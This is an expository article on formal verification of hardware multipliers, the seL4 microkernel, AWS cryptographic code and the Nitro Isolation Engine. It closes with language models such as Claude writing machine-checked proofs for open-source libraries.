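A hardware multiplier usually has three parts. The first forms partial products, the rows one writes down in long multiplication. To multiply *a* by *b* in binary, the circuit produces one row per bit of *b*. The row is 0 if the bit is 0, and *a* shifted to the bit's position if the bit is 1. For *b* = 5, or 101 in binary, the rows are *a*, 0 and 4*a*, which add up to 5*a*.

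Many designs use Booth encoding to reduce the number of rows. The common radix-4 version produces one row for every two bits of *b* and allows negative rows. For example, 7*a* normally takes three rows, *a*, 2*a* and 4*a*, but it also equals 8*a* − *a*, which takes two. Radix-8 and radix-16 encodings produce even fewer rows, but they need multiples such as 3*a* that the circuit cannot get by shifting. Temel (2024), in *Formal Verification of Booth Radix-8 and Radix-16 Multipliers*, notes that designers use the higher-radix encodings to save power.

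The second part, the compression tree, reduces all these rows to two. It consists of 3:2 compressors, each of which replaces three numbers with two that have the same total. A 3:2 compressor is a row of full adders, one for each bit position. The carries do not travel along the row but form a second output number, so all positions can work at the same time. For inputs 6, 3 and 1, the bits are:

| | Binary | Value |
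|---|---|---|
| x | 110 | 6 |
| y | 011 | 3 |
| z | 001 | 1 |
| Sum bits *s* | 100 | 4 |
| Carry bits *c* | 011 | 3 |

A carry counts double because it belongs one position further left, so the total is s + 2c = 4 + 6 = 10, the same as 6 + 3 + 1. The full-adder identity holds in every position, so s + 2c = x + y + z for whole numbers as well.

The third part is an ordinary adder that adds the last two rows. It is the only part where carries have to travel across the full width, so designers use fast adders there.

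Choosing which rows to compress first gives different trees. Wallace and Dadda trees, named after their inventors, are common choices.

### An 8-by-8 multiplier with ctv-cp

Manjrekar wrote ctv-cp, an experimental, verified clause processor that automates the ACL2 proof about the compression tree. An 8-by-8 multiplier with simple partial products shows how ctv-cp works.

The eight rows p0 to p7 pass through four levels of compressors, which reduce them to six, then four, three and two. One arrangement is:

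```
level 1:  (s1, c1) from p0, p1, p2        (s2, c2) from p3, p4, p5
level 2:  (s3, c3) from s1, 2·c1, s2      (s4, c4) from 2·c2, p6, p7
level 3:  (s5, c5) from s3, 2·c3, s4
level 4:  (s6, c6) from s5, 2·c5, 2·c4
result:   s6 + 2·c6
```

The proof starts from the result and applies the identity to one compressor after another:

```
s6 + 2·c6
  = s5 + 2·c5 + 2·c4                       level 4
  = s3 + 2·c3 + s4 + 2·c4                  level 3
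  = s1 + 2·c1 + s2 + 2·c2 + p6 + p7        level 2
  = p0 + p1 + p2 + p3 + p4 + p5 + p6 + p7  level 1
```

The circuit keeps only 16 bits of each number, which is enough for the product of two 8-bit numbers.

Doing this by hand for a large tree means applying the same lemma repeatedly. The clause processor does it at the level of single bits. It first writes the last addition as a list of 32 bits, 16 from each number, with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on. It then replaces each sum or carry bit with its definition in terms of the three inputs of its full adder.

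Whenever the list contains a sum bit of weight 2^k and a carry bit of weight 2^(k+1) with the same three inputs, ctv-cp replaces the pair with those inputs, each with weight 2^k. The full-adder identity justifies this step. After the last level, only bits of p0 to p7 remain. ACL2 has processed the specification, p0 + p1 + ... + p7, in the same way, so the two sides are identical.

The expressions stay small because each pair disappears as soon as it is complete. The list never has more entries than the number of partial products times the width of the result, here 8 × 16 = 128.

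The largest multipliers on which Arm had used ctv-cp by 2025 had 64-by-64-bit Wallace and Dadda trees, and the tool processed each in less than a second. The main benefit is that engineers can now copy the RTL's tree directly into the RAC model without making the ACL2 proof harder. The equivalence checker then compares two descriptions with the same structure.

The procedure covers only the tree and the final addition. Verifiers still have to prove that the partial products add up to a·b, and Manjrekar planned to automate this next. ctv-cp stops with an error on any expression it does not recognise.

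### VeSCMul

VeSCMul is a more ambitious tool that verifies a whole multiplier, including its partial products, directly from the Verilog. *VeSCMul* (Temel, 2024) describes the tool as a packaged and extended version of the rewriting method with *s* and *c* functions that Temel and colleagues introduced in 2020. The user names the Verilog file and states what the circuit should compute, and the tool usually completes the verification without further help.

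VeSCMul can also handle flattened designs, in which the adders are no longer separate modules, while the 2020 version could not. It first searches the gates for patterns that form adders. If rewriting doesn't prove the circuit correct, VeSCMul can pass the simplified problem to a SAT solver, which may complete the proof or find inputs that produce a wrong output.

Temel compared VeSCMul with two tools based on computer algebra, RevSCA2 and AMulet1. These represent each gate as a polynomial, so an AND gate with inputs *x* and *y* becomes x·y, and an OR gate becomes x + y − x·y. The tools start with the number that the output bits represent, subtract the product of the inputs, a·b, and replace each signal with the polynomial for its gate. If the circuit is correct, the result is 0, but the intermediate polynomials can become enormous.

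The table gives some of the results. Each entry is the average time of the successful proofs, with the proportion of designs verified in brackets.

| Operands and encoding | Designs | RevSCA2 | AMulet1 | VeSCMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64, simple | 54 | 11 s (77%) | 1.9 s (100%) | 1.7 s (100%) |
| 64 × 64, radix-4 | 240 | 19 s (75%) | 4.9 s (88%) | 2.8 s (90%) |
| 64 × 64, radix-8 | 48 | 1,630 s (19%) | none in 1 hour | 2.7 s (100%) |
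| 256 × 256, radix-4 | 48 | none in 4.5 hours | 9,529 s (91%) | 33 s (100%) |
| 1,024 × 1,024, radix-4 | 6 | none in 4.5 hours | none in 4.5 hours | 776 s (100%) |

AMulet1 is nearly as good as VeSCMul on common 64-bit designs, but VeSCMul does better with larger numbers and more complicated encodings. Temel, who wrote VeSCMul, ran the comparison, but the benchmarks are public. The comparison used the older AMulet1 because its successor timed out on most of them. In another test, on about 7,500 randomly generated designs, VeSCMul verified 98% without help and could verify the others after the user described the design's structure.

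Arm could not use VeSCMul as it was because the tool does not support the library functions that appear in translated RAC code. Manjrekar found it easier to write a new clause processor, ctv-cp, than a translator between that code and VeSCMul, and says ctv-cp gives helpful messages when a proof fails. The two tools' timings are not directly comparable because VeSCMul also verifies the partial products and works on the RTL itself.

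### Multipliers inside larger circuits

Real processors often don't contain a separate multiplier to verify. Temel and Hunt give the example of a circuit that computes a·b + c. Feeding c into the compression tree as another row is faster than putting an adder after a complete multiplier, because one final adder then serves both operations and carries travel across the full width only once. No signal in the faster circuit holds a·b, so a tool that only recognises complete multipliers cannot verify it.

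Processors also reuse the same hardware for several operations. One of Temel and Hunt's test circuits contains four 32-by-32-bit multipliers. It can use them separately, add their results, or combine them into one 64-by-64-bit multiplier. In such cases, verifiers set the control inputs to select one operation at a time, as Hunt and Swords did for Centaur's adder.

Many instructions return only part of the product. In computer algebra methods, the polynomials cancel when all output bits are present, but the intermediate expressions can grow exponentially if the circuit discards some of those bits. VeSCMul avoids this problem by representing each output bit separately. It took 2.0 seconds to verify a circuit that adds eight 16-by-16-bit products and a 32-bit number, and 1.8 seconds for a 64-by-64-bit multiplier that returns only the middle 64 bits.

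Temel, who worked at Intel, reports that VeSCMul verified commercial designs for Intel's x86 instructions with results similar to those on the public benchmarks. The designs included multiplication with addition, sums of products, and results limited to a maximum value. Verifying some of them required a SAT solver for the additional logic. Companies had previously verified such designs largely by hand, and a small change in the design could break the proof. Temel's account is the clearest public evidence that ACL2 tools developed at Centaur remained in use on Intel's own processors.

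Verifying floating-point multiplication still requires a person to split the problem. At Intel, VeSCMul handled the integer multiplication inside the unit, and SAT solving handled much of the rest, such as shifting and rounding. Complete verification of 32-bit and 64-bit operations this way took less than an hour, including fused multiply-add, which computes a·b + c with a single rounding at the end.

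### Newer tools and the remaining limits

Computer algebra tools can now handle a similar range of designs. Li, Li and Xu (2026) present *Arisca*, an open-source tool that accepts specifications with any combination of additions and multiplications. For example, a user can write `[4] * [3] + [7]` to specify a circuit that multiplies a 4-bit number by a 3-bit one and adds a 7-bit number. Users can also choose between several strategies for keeping the polynomials small, because no single strategy works for all designs.

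Li and colleagues state that VeSCMul cannot handle completely flattened circuits. Temel's results contradict this, as does the tool's manual page, ACL2's *VESCMUL*, which lists flattened designs as supported. But their broader concern is reasonable. Before manufacture, synthesis software rearranges a circuit's gates to make it smaller and faster, which can break up the adder patterns that VeSCMul looks for. Arisca takes gate-level circuits and tries to recover the adders from them.

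General-purpose solvers still have difficulty with multiplication. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) reports that all of them, including Lean's verified bit-blaster, hit a "multiplier wall" on fused multiply-add. The project used automatic solvers for the operations they could handle and wrote structured Lean proofs for the rest. To show that two versions of fused multiply-add agree, the project arranged the proof so that the multiplier appears on both sides and cancels out.

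## Operating-system kernels and cloud hypervisors: seL4 and Amazon

Operating-system kernels have no published standard like the one for floating-point arithmetic. A kernel's specification has to describe the effect of every request a program can make in every state the machine can reach. Researchers at the Australian institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) wrote such a specification for their own kernel, seL4, and proved that its C code meets it. They finished the proof on July 29, 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

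The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted control of the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which leaves device drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. It provides threads, separate address spaces, messages between programs, and capabilities, which are tokens that give a program particular rights to a particular object, such as a page of memory. The kernel consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009, *seL4*). The seL4 proof covers the result of every kernel call, whereas the AAMP7G and INTEGRITY-178B proofs established only that partitions stay separate.

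The team used Isabelle/HOL, which leaves more of the proof to its users than ACL2 does.

### Refinement from the specification to C

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows how they differ.

| Description | Size | How it chooses the next thread |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | Takes any thread that is ready, or the idle thread |
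| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, translated from 5,700 lines of Haskell | Searches the queues from highest to lowest priority and takes the first ready thread |
| Implementation | 8,700 lines of C | Does the same search with arrays and pointers |

Suppose threads A and B are ready and A has the higher priority. The abstract specification allows A, B or the idle thread to run next. The executable specification chooses A, which is allowed, so this step is a correct refinement. If the C code chose a thread that was still waiting for a message, no abstract step would match and the proof would fail.

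The general condition uses a relation R between abstract and concrete states:

```
if    R(a, s) and the concrete kernel can step from s to s',
then  the abstract kernel can step from a to some a' with R(a', s')
```

For example, the abstract specification uses a tree to record which capability came from which, while the executable one uses a doubly linked list. R holds only if the list represents the tree. If R holds at the start, induction on the number of steps shows that every run of the concrete kernel matches a run that the abstract specification allows.

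Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The second result is useful by itself because only the executable specification requires the scheduler to respect priorities.

In the model, user programs can change anything they have access to, in any way, between kernel calls, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. It also implies that the kernel never follows a null pointer and that every kernel call eventually returns.

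The kernel's designers used the Haskell program to run and test their ideas before writing the C version. They rewrote it in C by hand because Haskell programs need a large runtime system that would have been hard to verify. Nobody has to trust the translation from Haskell into Isabelle, since a mistake there would only change the intermediate description. But a mistake in translating the C code into Isabelle could make the theorem describe a different program from the one that runs.

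### What every kernel call must preserve

The refinement condition usually fails for arbitrary states. If a pointer leads to a page table instead of the thread it should lead to, the kernel can do almost anything. The team therefore proved more than 150 invariants about the kernel's data. The induction is over system calls and interrupts, each of which must preserve every invariant.

Some invariants are simple, for example that kernel objects do not overlap and that each pointer refers to an object of the right type. Another is that in a doubly linked list, if *x* points forward to *y*, then *y* must point back to *x*. To remove *y* from the list *x*, *y*, *z*, the kernel first makes *x* point to *z*. Because *z* still points back to *y*, the invariant is false until the kernel makes *z* point back to *x*.

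If an interrupt arrived between two steps of a list update, other code could run while the list was inconsistent. seL4 therefore keeps interrupts off while the kernel runs and checks for waiting ones only at a few chosen points. This makes the proof much easier, but the designers had to choose enough points to keep the response to interrupts fast.

The hardest invariants justify shortcuts. Before the kernel reuses a region of memory, it has to be sure that nobody is still using an object there. Searching the whole system for references would be slow, so seL4 only checks whether the capability for that region has any descendants in the tree. Two invariants, in simplified form, explain why this is enough:

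- If an object is in use, some capability points to it.
- If a capability points to an object inside the region, it is a descendant of the region's capability.

If the region's capability has no descendants, no capability points to an object inside the region, so no object there is in use. The proof must then show that every other kernel operation preserves both facts, including operations unrelated to reusing memory.

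For this reason, the effort a change requires depends less on its length than on the invariants it affects. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Another change let the kernel create single-use capabilities for replying to messages. It affected less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

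### Effort, bugs and speed

The proof took about 20 person-years, including the tools and libraries the team had to build first. Klein and colleagues divide the work as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel, including the Haskell version | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | About 9 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | Less than 3 |

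Invariants accounted for 80% of the effort in the third row, or about 6.4 person-years. The proof about the C code took less effort because the team had already established the important invariants one level up. They estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years.

*The HACMS program* compares seL4 with CompCert, a C compiler that took only three person-years to write and verify. It suggests two reasons why seL4 took more effort. First, a compiler's correctness can be stated in one sentence: the output program must behave as the input program does. Second, a compiler works in separate passes, each with its own proof, while the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another.

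seL4's developers have also compared their costs with those of conventional security certification, but their figures conflict. Klein and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code for level EAL6, or $87 million for seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, gives $1,000 per line on its website, or $8.7 million. With a tenfold disagreement, this comparison is weak evidence that proof is the cheaper option.

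Testing and student projects found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that someone had forgotten to update. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but the code checked for 0. Many of these small errors could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. None was a flaw in an algorithm, because the first proof had already exposed those. That proof led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of which corrected bugs.

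The C code had seen only limited use, so the ratio of 144 to 16 does not show how the proof would compare with thorough testing. But simple typing errors also survived in the executable specification, which the developers considered relatively well tested.

The verified kernel is also fast. The critical operation in a microkernel is sending a message from one program to another. In 2009 this took 224 processor cycles in seL4, compared with 206 in a related commercial kernel that used handwritten assembly code. The proof did not yet cover seL4's fast message-passing code, but the team later verified a version that took 227 cycles.

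### From C to the binary, and from correctness to security

A proof about C code does not rule out bugs introduced by the compiler. Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that the team addressed this through translation validation. After GCC, an ordinary compiler, produces the kernel's binary, a separate set of tools proves that the binary behaves as the C code does in the correctness proof. A bug in GCC would make this check fail, so nobody has to verify GCC's hundreds of thousands of lines.

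The alternative is a verified compiler such as CompCert. When researchers tested compilers with random programs, they found wrong-code errors in the middle stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert. The bugs they found in CompCert were in a part its developers had not yet verified and in its model of the hardware.

Further proofs show that the specification prevents one program from changing another's data without authorisation (integrity), learning its secrets (confidentiality) or taking away its resources (availability). These security properties also apply to the C code because it refines the specification. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* adds that they hold only if the system's designer sets up the capabilities correctly. Confidentiality, for example, holds between groups of threads that the scheduler runs in separate time periods, but not between arbitrary threads.

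seL4's developers also calculated upper limits on how long kernel operations take on an ARM11 processor, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. These limits help designers of real-time systems, but they do not stop programs from leaking information through timing, which Heiser still lists as unsolved.

### The HACMS helicopter

The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 against professional attackers in its HACMS programme. The attackers first spent six weeks on unmodified vehicles, with access to the source code and documentation, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They took control of a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

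Researchers then rebuilt much of the quadcopter's software. In the second phase, they installed seL4 on its mission computer and divided the software into two partitions. One held the verified software for critical tasks, including communication with the ground. The other held Linux and a camera application, to represent the unverified software that real systems contain. Boeing similarly set up its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two optional pilots.

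The attackers again had six weeks and full knowledge of the system, including its source code. This time they also had root access to the Linux partition, so they could install and run any program there. They could not break into the vehicles remotely, escape from the partition, or disrupt the vehicles' operation. In one test they attacked from inside the Linux partition while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the camera application, but the flight functions continued normally. On the helicopter, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

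The rules excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. The researchers had also rewritten much of the quadcopter's flight software in a safer language and made it reject unauthenticated messages, so seL4 was not the only reason the remote attacks failed. The attack from the Linux partition tested the kernel more directly, because seL4 separated the attackers' code from the critical software.

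In a third phase, the researchers added a verified monitor that keeps the helicopter inside a permitted area. Neither a maintenance worker loading malicious software nor an infected camera module could make the helicopter leave that area.

### Products and verified configurations

According to Heiser, the Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in electric cars since the ONVO L60 of 2024, MEP uses it in a system for communication between aircraft and the ground, and it runs in national security systems. Heiser admits that seL4 is difficult to use because it provides no file system, network functions or device drivers. Most teams that deployed it successfully had close help from its creators or hired several UNSW graduates. New operating systems built on seL4, such as LionsOS and Kry10 OS, supply the missing services.

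These products have the guarantees only if they use configurations that the proofs cover, and Heiser does not give their configurations. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with more recent announcements. Not every board or option in each family has all the listed proofs.

| Processor family | C code correct | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
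| Arm, 32-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arm, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| x86, 64-bit | Yes, except the fast message route | No | No | No |

*seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced the binary proof for RISC-V, the first for a 64-bit processor. The proof of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm dates from 2026. That year verifiers also completed a correctness proof on RISC-V for the version of seL4 that limits how much processor time each task can use.

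All these proofs are for a single processor core. Most large processors now have several cores, and two cores can change the same data at the same moment, which the single-core proofs assume cannot happen. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules proofs of a multicore design for the third quarter of 2028. No verified configuration covers the code that starts the kernel or the hardware that restricts which parts of memory a device can access.

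The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. The Foundation has an interest in that claim, but it also publishes defects found outside that code. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical defect that affected every earlier version, including verified configurations for 32-bit Arm. A program with enough authority could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to clean the processor's cache for a page that was no longer mapped. Klein and colleagues had listed cache management among the proof's assumptions in 2009.

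The same release fixed a more dangerous bug in an unverified x86 configuration. The bug let a malicious virtual machine and its monitor run their own code inside the kernel. Before the next release, 17.0.0, developers audited code that the proofs do not cover. The AI company Anthropic reported several of the issues the developers fixed.

### Amazon's cryptographic machine code

Cryptography requires arithmetic on integers with hundreds or thousands of bits, which programs store as several words because the registers of a 64-bit processor hold only 64 bits each. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, develops s2n-bignum, a library for this arithmetic with separate machine code for x86 and Arm. According to the library's documentation, *s2n-bignum*, each function comes with a HOL Light proof that its mathematical result is correct. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light and earlier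 used it at Intel, works on the project.

As in Yu's proofs about the Motorola 68020, each theorem is about how the instruction bytes behave when run on a formal model of the processor. Because the proof covers the final machine code, AWS can use an automatic optimiser called SLOTHY without assuming that it is correct.

One of the simplest routines adds two integers. The copy in the OpenBSD operating system, OpenBSD's *bignum_add.S*, has a comment that states what it should do: put *x* + *y* in *z*, keep only the lowest *p* words, and return the final carry. If both inputs have *p* words, the central loop works like this:

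```
c = 0
for i = 0 to p − 1:
    add x[i], y[i] and c
    store the low word of the result in z[i] and its carry in c
return c
```

Let B be 2^64, and let X_i, Y_i and Z_i be the values of the lowest *i* words of *x*, *y* and *z*. The loop invariant is

```
Z_i + c·B^i = X_i + Y_i
```

The part of the sum already stored, together with the pending carry, equals the sum of the words read so far. With decimal digits instead of 64-bit words, B is 10, and adding 478 and 356 gives:

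| Digits added | Stored in z | Carry | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0·1 = 0 + 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 + 1·10 = 8 + 6 |
| 2 | 34 | 1 | 34 + 1·100 = 78 + 56 |
| 3 | 834 | 0 | 834 + 0·1000 = 478 + 356 |

For the induction step, let c' be the new carry. The processor's addition guarantees that z[i] + B·c' = x[i] + y[i] + c, which is the full-adder identity with words in place of bits. Then:

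```
Z_(i+1) + c'·B^(i+1)
  = Z_i + B^i·(z[i] + B·c')             separate the new word
  = Z_i + B^i·(x[i] + y[i] + c)         the processor's addition
  = (Z_i + c·B^i) + B^i·(x[i] + y[i])   algebra
  = X_i + Y_i + B^i·(x[i] + y[i])       invariant for i
  = X_(i+1) + Y_(i+1)
```

After *p* passes, the invariant gives Z_p + c·B^p = x + y, as the contract requires. The proof works for any number of words.

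There is more to prove about machine code. The code must not overwrite a word of *x* or *y* before reading it. On x86, the carry is stored in a flag that many instructions change. Counting down the loop's remaining passes with an ordinary subtraction would overwrite the carry, but the decrement instruction preserves it. The processor model includes these effects, so the proof would fail if the loop used subtraction.

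An attacker may learn a secret key from how long a cryptographic calculation takes, even if the result is correct. AWS therefore writes its cryptographic routines in a "constant-time" style, and since late 2025 it has also proved this property for the s2n-bignum functions that its main cryptographic library uses. The proofs show that the sequence of instructions and the memory addresses do not depend on secrets, and that the code avoids instructions whose duration may depend on their inputs, such as division. They address part of the timing problem that the AAMP7G and INTEGRITY-178B theorems left out, provided the model is correct about which instructions have variable timing.

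Constant time is a property of two runs of the same program with different secrets. Mazzucato and colleagues developed a logic for such properties and applied it to s2n-bignum. It can also compare two different programs, for example to show that an optimised routine gives the same results as a simpler one.

The main library, AWS-LC, is open source. AWS (2024) shows how the proofs fit together for one AWS-LC function, which lets two parties agree on a secret key. The tool SAW checks the function against a specification but assumes that the basic arithmetic is correct. The proofs of s2n-bignum and of another library, fiat-crypto, support that assumption. AWS then translates the specification into the prover Coq to show that it performs the intended mathematical operation. No single prover checks the whole argument, so a mismatch between the tools' definitions could go unnoticed.

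The library has since grown beyond large-number arithmetic. AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes a routine for encrypting data on Arm processors. The routine's proof was the largest in the library at the time. On a typical 512-byte input, the new code was about as fast as the old or slightly faster.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

A cloud provider runs different customers' programs on the same computer, each in its own virtual machine. The software that divides the computer between the virtual machines is called a hypervisor. Amazon's Nitro Hypervisor had kept virtual machines isolated from each other since 2017, but it also contained device drivers and business logic. Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that this additional code made isolation much harder to prove.

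AWS therefore moved the isolation into a small new program, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it no longer has direct access to their memory or registers. It has to send the engine a request, called a hypercall, which the engine checks before acting. The engine also erases memory before giving it to another customer.

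The engine is written in μRust, a subset of Rust that leaves out features that are hard to reason about. For each function, the verifiers specify what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. They work backwards through the code to calculate the weakest condition under which it succeeds. For example, if the code adds two 8-bit numbers *x* and *y*, the condition is that *x* + *y* is at most 255. A specification that limits each number to at most 100 satisfies this condition.

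The specifications use separation logic, in which the formula P ∗ Q means that memory has two parts with no address in common, where P is true of one and Q of the other. If a function turns P into P', it also turns P ∗ Q into P' ∗ Q for any Q. Verifiers therefore don't have to prove separately that each write leaves every other record unchanged, which took a lot of work for the AAMP7G.

Even so, the specifications are long. In one case, a virtual processor requests that the engine switch it on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the engine returns the error code "AlreadyOn" and changes nothing else. The formula for this case still has to describe all the state that stays the same.

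The proofs show that the verified functions meet their specifications, always terminate, and never cause a memory or runtime error. A refinement proof connects these results to a simpler model of the engine, in which each hypercall is a single step. The team proved confidentiality for this model by comparing two states, much as the AAMP7G proof does. States that look the same to an observer before a step must still look the same afterwards, except for information that a virtual machine may release. The team also proved integrity, which means that operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another.

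Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs, a total that had grown to 330,000 by 2026. Mulligan also described the correctness proof as covering all operations, but Becker, Chong and colleagues, in a 2026 conference abstract, list narrower coverage, which includes the main hypercalls for managing virtual machines, power management, and some memory-fault handling. Coverage of attached-device management and the virtual interrupt controller was still to come.

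The engine runs on Amazon's Graviton5 processors, which have 192 cores, and customers cannot switch it off. Mulligan reports that the team used two other tools, Iris and Verus, to verify the locks and barriers that coordinate the cores. seL4 has no completed multicore proof. However, Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* lists the Rust compiler among the assumptions, while seL4's binary proofs avoid the need to trust its C compiler.

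seL4's code and proofs have been public since 2014. AWS has published the general part of its proof tools and plans to let third parties inspect the engine's code and proofs. Neither Saidi nor Amazon Science gives staffing figures, speed measurements or examples of bugs that the proof exposed, so it is hard to judge the project's cost and benefits. The staffing of s2n-bignum is also unclear.

### Writing code for a proof

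*The HACMS program* advises against verifying existing code. Anyone verifying an old program has to work out from the code what its developers intended and which invariants they relied on. Developers who write the program and the proof together can also choose simpler designs wherever several would work.

The seL4 programmers accepted many restrictions to make the proof easier. Their C code contains no `goto` and no calls through function pointers, and it never takes the address of a local variable. The kernel still took only 2.2 person-years to write, including the Haskell version, compared with a standard estimate of four for a program of its size. But seL4's developers did not also verify a conventional kernel, so nobody can measure how much the approach reduced the work of the proof.

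Other deployments show that verifying existing code is possible. Yu verified Berkeley's string functions, and Seidel verified an AMD multiplier whose designers had done nothing to make the proof easier. In both cases, the specification was short and came from outside the code. Rockwell Collins proved only how information flows in INTEGRITY-178B, an existing kernel, using a model that people had to compare with the code by hand.

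Heiser reports that the effort of verifying a kernel grows with the square of its specification's length, so doubling the specification takes about four times the work. That is a strong reason to move as much as possible out of the verified part, as AWS did. But the proof then covers less of what customers depend on. The unverified Nitro Hypervisor schedules virtual machines, so a bug there could stop a customer's machine even if it could not expose the machine's data.

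## Proofs written by language models: open-source libraries and chip designs

In all the deployments so far, people had to find the lemmas and invariants, and the whole seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. By 2026, language models could do much of this work.

Most mistakes a language model makes in a proof only waste time. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for these models because the proof checker rejects every invalid attempt and the model has to try again. The routine resembles ACL2's Method, except that the model, not a person, reads the failed goals and proposes the next lemma.

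Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage, when Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps on its own but needed an expert to manage the whole project. In February 2026 the company Theorem published *lf-lean*, a verified translation of all 1,276 statements in an introductory logic textbook from Rocq to Lean. Theorem reports about 2 person-days of human effort and estimates that the same work by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. The ratio of 350 to 1 depends on that estimate, because nobody did the translation by hand. Textbook exercises are also much tidier than software in everyday use.

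### From fuzz tests to theorems

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and Theorem reported a much larger project on ordinary software, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a small program that calls the library, and reports any input that makes the program crash. The project turned these existing tests into theorems:

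```
fuzz test:  for each input tried,
            the program exits normally
theorem:    for every input under 64 MB,
            the program exits normally
```

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a test that exits normally has had no crashes, memory-safety errors or failed assertions. An assertion is a check that a programmer writes into the code. If a test compresses a file, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the theorem that the test exits normally also proves that the two are equal.

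The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so the proofs have to reason about all of them at once. A made-up example shows how. Suppose a program reads a length *n* from the first byte of its input and then copies *n* more bytes into a buffer with room for 100:

```
n = first byte of the input
if n > 100, reject the input
for i = 0 to n − 1:
    buffer[i] = next byte of the input
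```

At every write, *i* is less than *n* and *n* is at most 100, so the write lands inside the buffer. This invariant holds for every input. Without the second line, the prover cannot show that *n* is at most 100, and the failed goal indicates which check is missing. A fuzzer would also find this bug quickly, since most first bytes are above 100, but it could easily miss a similar bug that needs an unusual combination of several fields.

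Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq. The kernel, the small part of Rocq that checks finished proofs, verified them against the stated properties. The theorems are about programs compiled for RISC-V, an openly published instruction set, so nobody had to define the meaning of C or trust a compiler, as in Yu's work on the Motorola 68020.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. A binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. By comparison, all the models and proofs for Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine came to 330,000 lines. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, because a language model that isn't expected to be concise can write very long proofs.

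Anthropic said the work took a few weeks, and fifteen people signed the report. If all of them had worked on it full-time for a month, the human effort would have been a little over one person-year for 123 libraries. This rough figure leaves out the cost of computing and any tools the team had built beforehand. The theorem proved for each program is also weaker than seL4's, which describes the result of every kernel call. Still, hardly anyone would have attempted even the weaker theorem for 123 existing libraries when people had to write the proofs themselves.

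### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs during the proofs and prepared fixes for them. One, now listed as CVE-2026-56132, was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Others were logic errors. Fuzzing had missed them, just as tens of millions of test cases had missed the flaws in AMD's Athlon.

If a program needed a fix, the theorem covers the repaired version, so users benefit only after they update. Anthropic published the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and EconoTimes reports that the company also released specifications for programs that Claude could not prove correct. Outsiders can therefore rerun some of the proofs and try to complete the missing ones.

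In two cases, the project also addressed more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the public standard RFC 1950. Claude also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved with the tool Verus that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard interpreter.

CPython is a large C program with no mathematical definition that such a proof could use, so the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters, much as Centaur compared its specifications with Intel and AMD chips. According to OpenNET, the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

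### How much of the machine the model covers

A program needs Linux to allocate memory, read input and exit normally, so the model had to describe these operations as well as the RISC-V instructions. The model allows only one thread and a fixed amount of memory. The programs are static, so each is a single file containing all the library code it uses.

The theorems therefore do not cover errors that depend on thread timing, libraries loaded at run time, or faulty hardware. Anthropic also acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors. Compiling the same source code for x86 produces different machine code, to which the theorem does not apply. The RISC-V proof is still good evidence that the source code has no ordinary buffer overflow on the tested path, but it does not rule out, for example, a bug in the x86 compiler.

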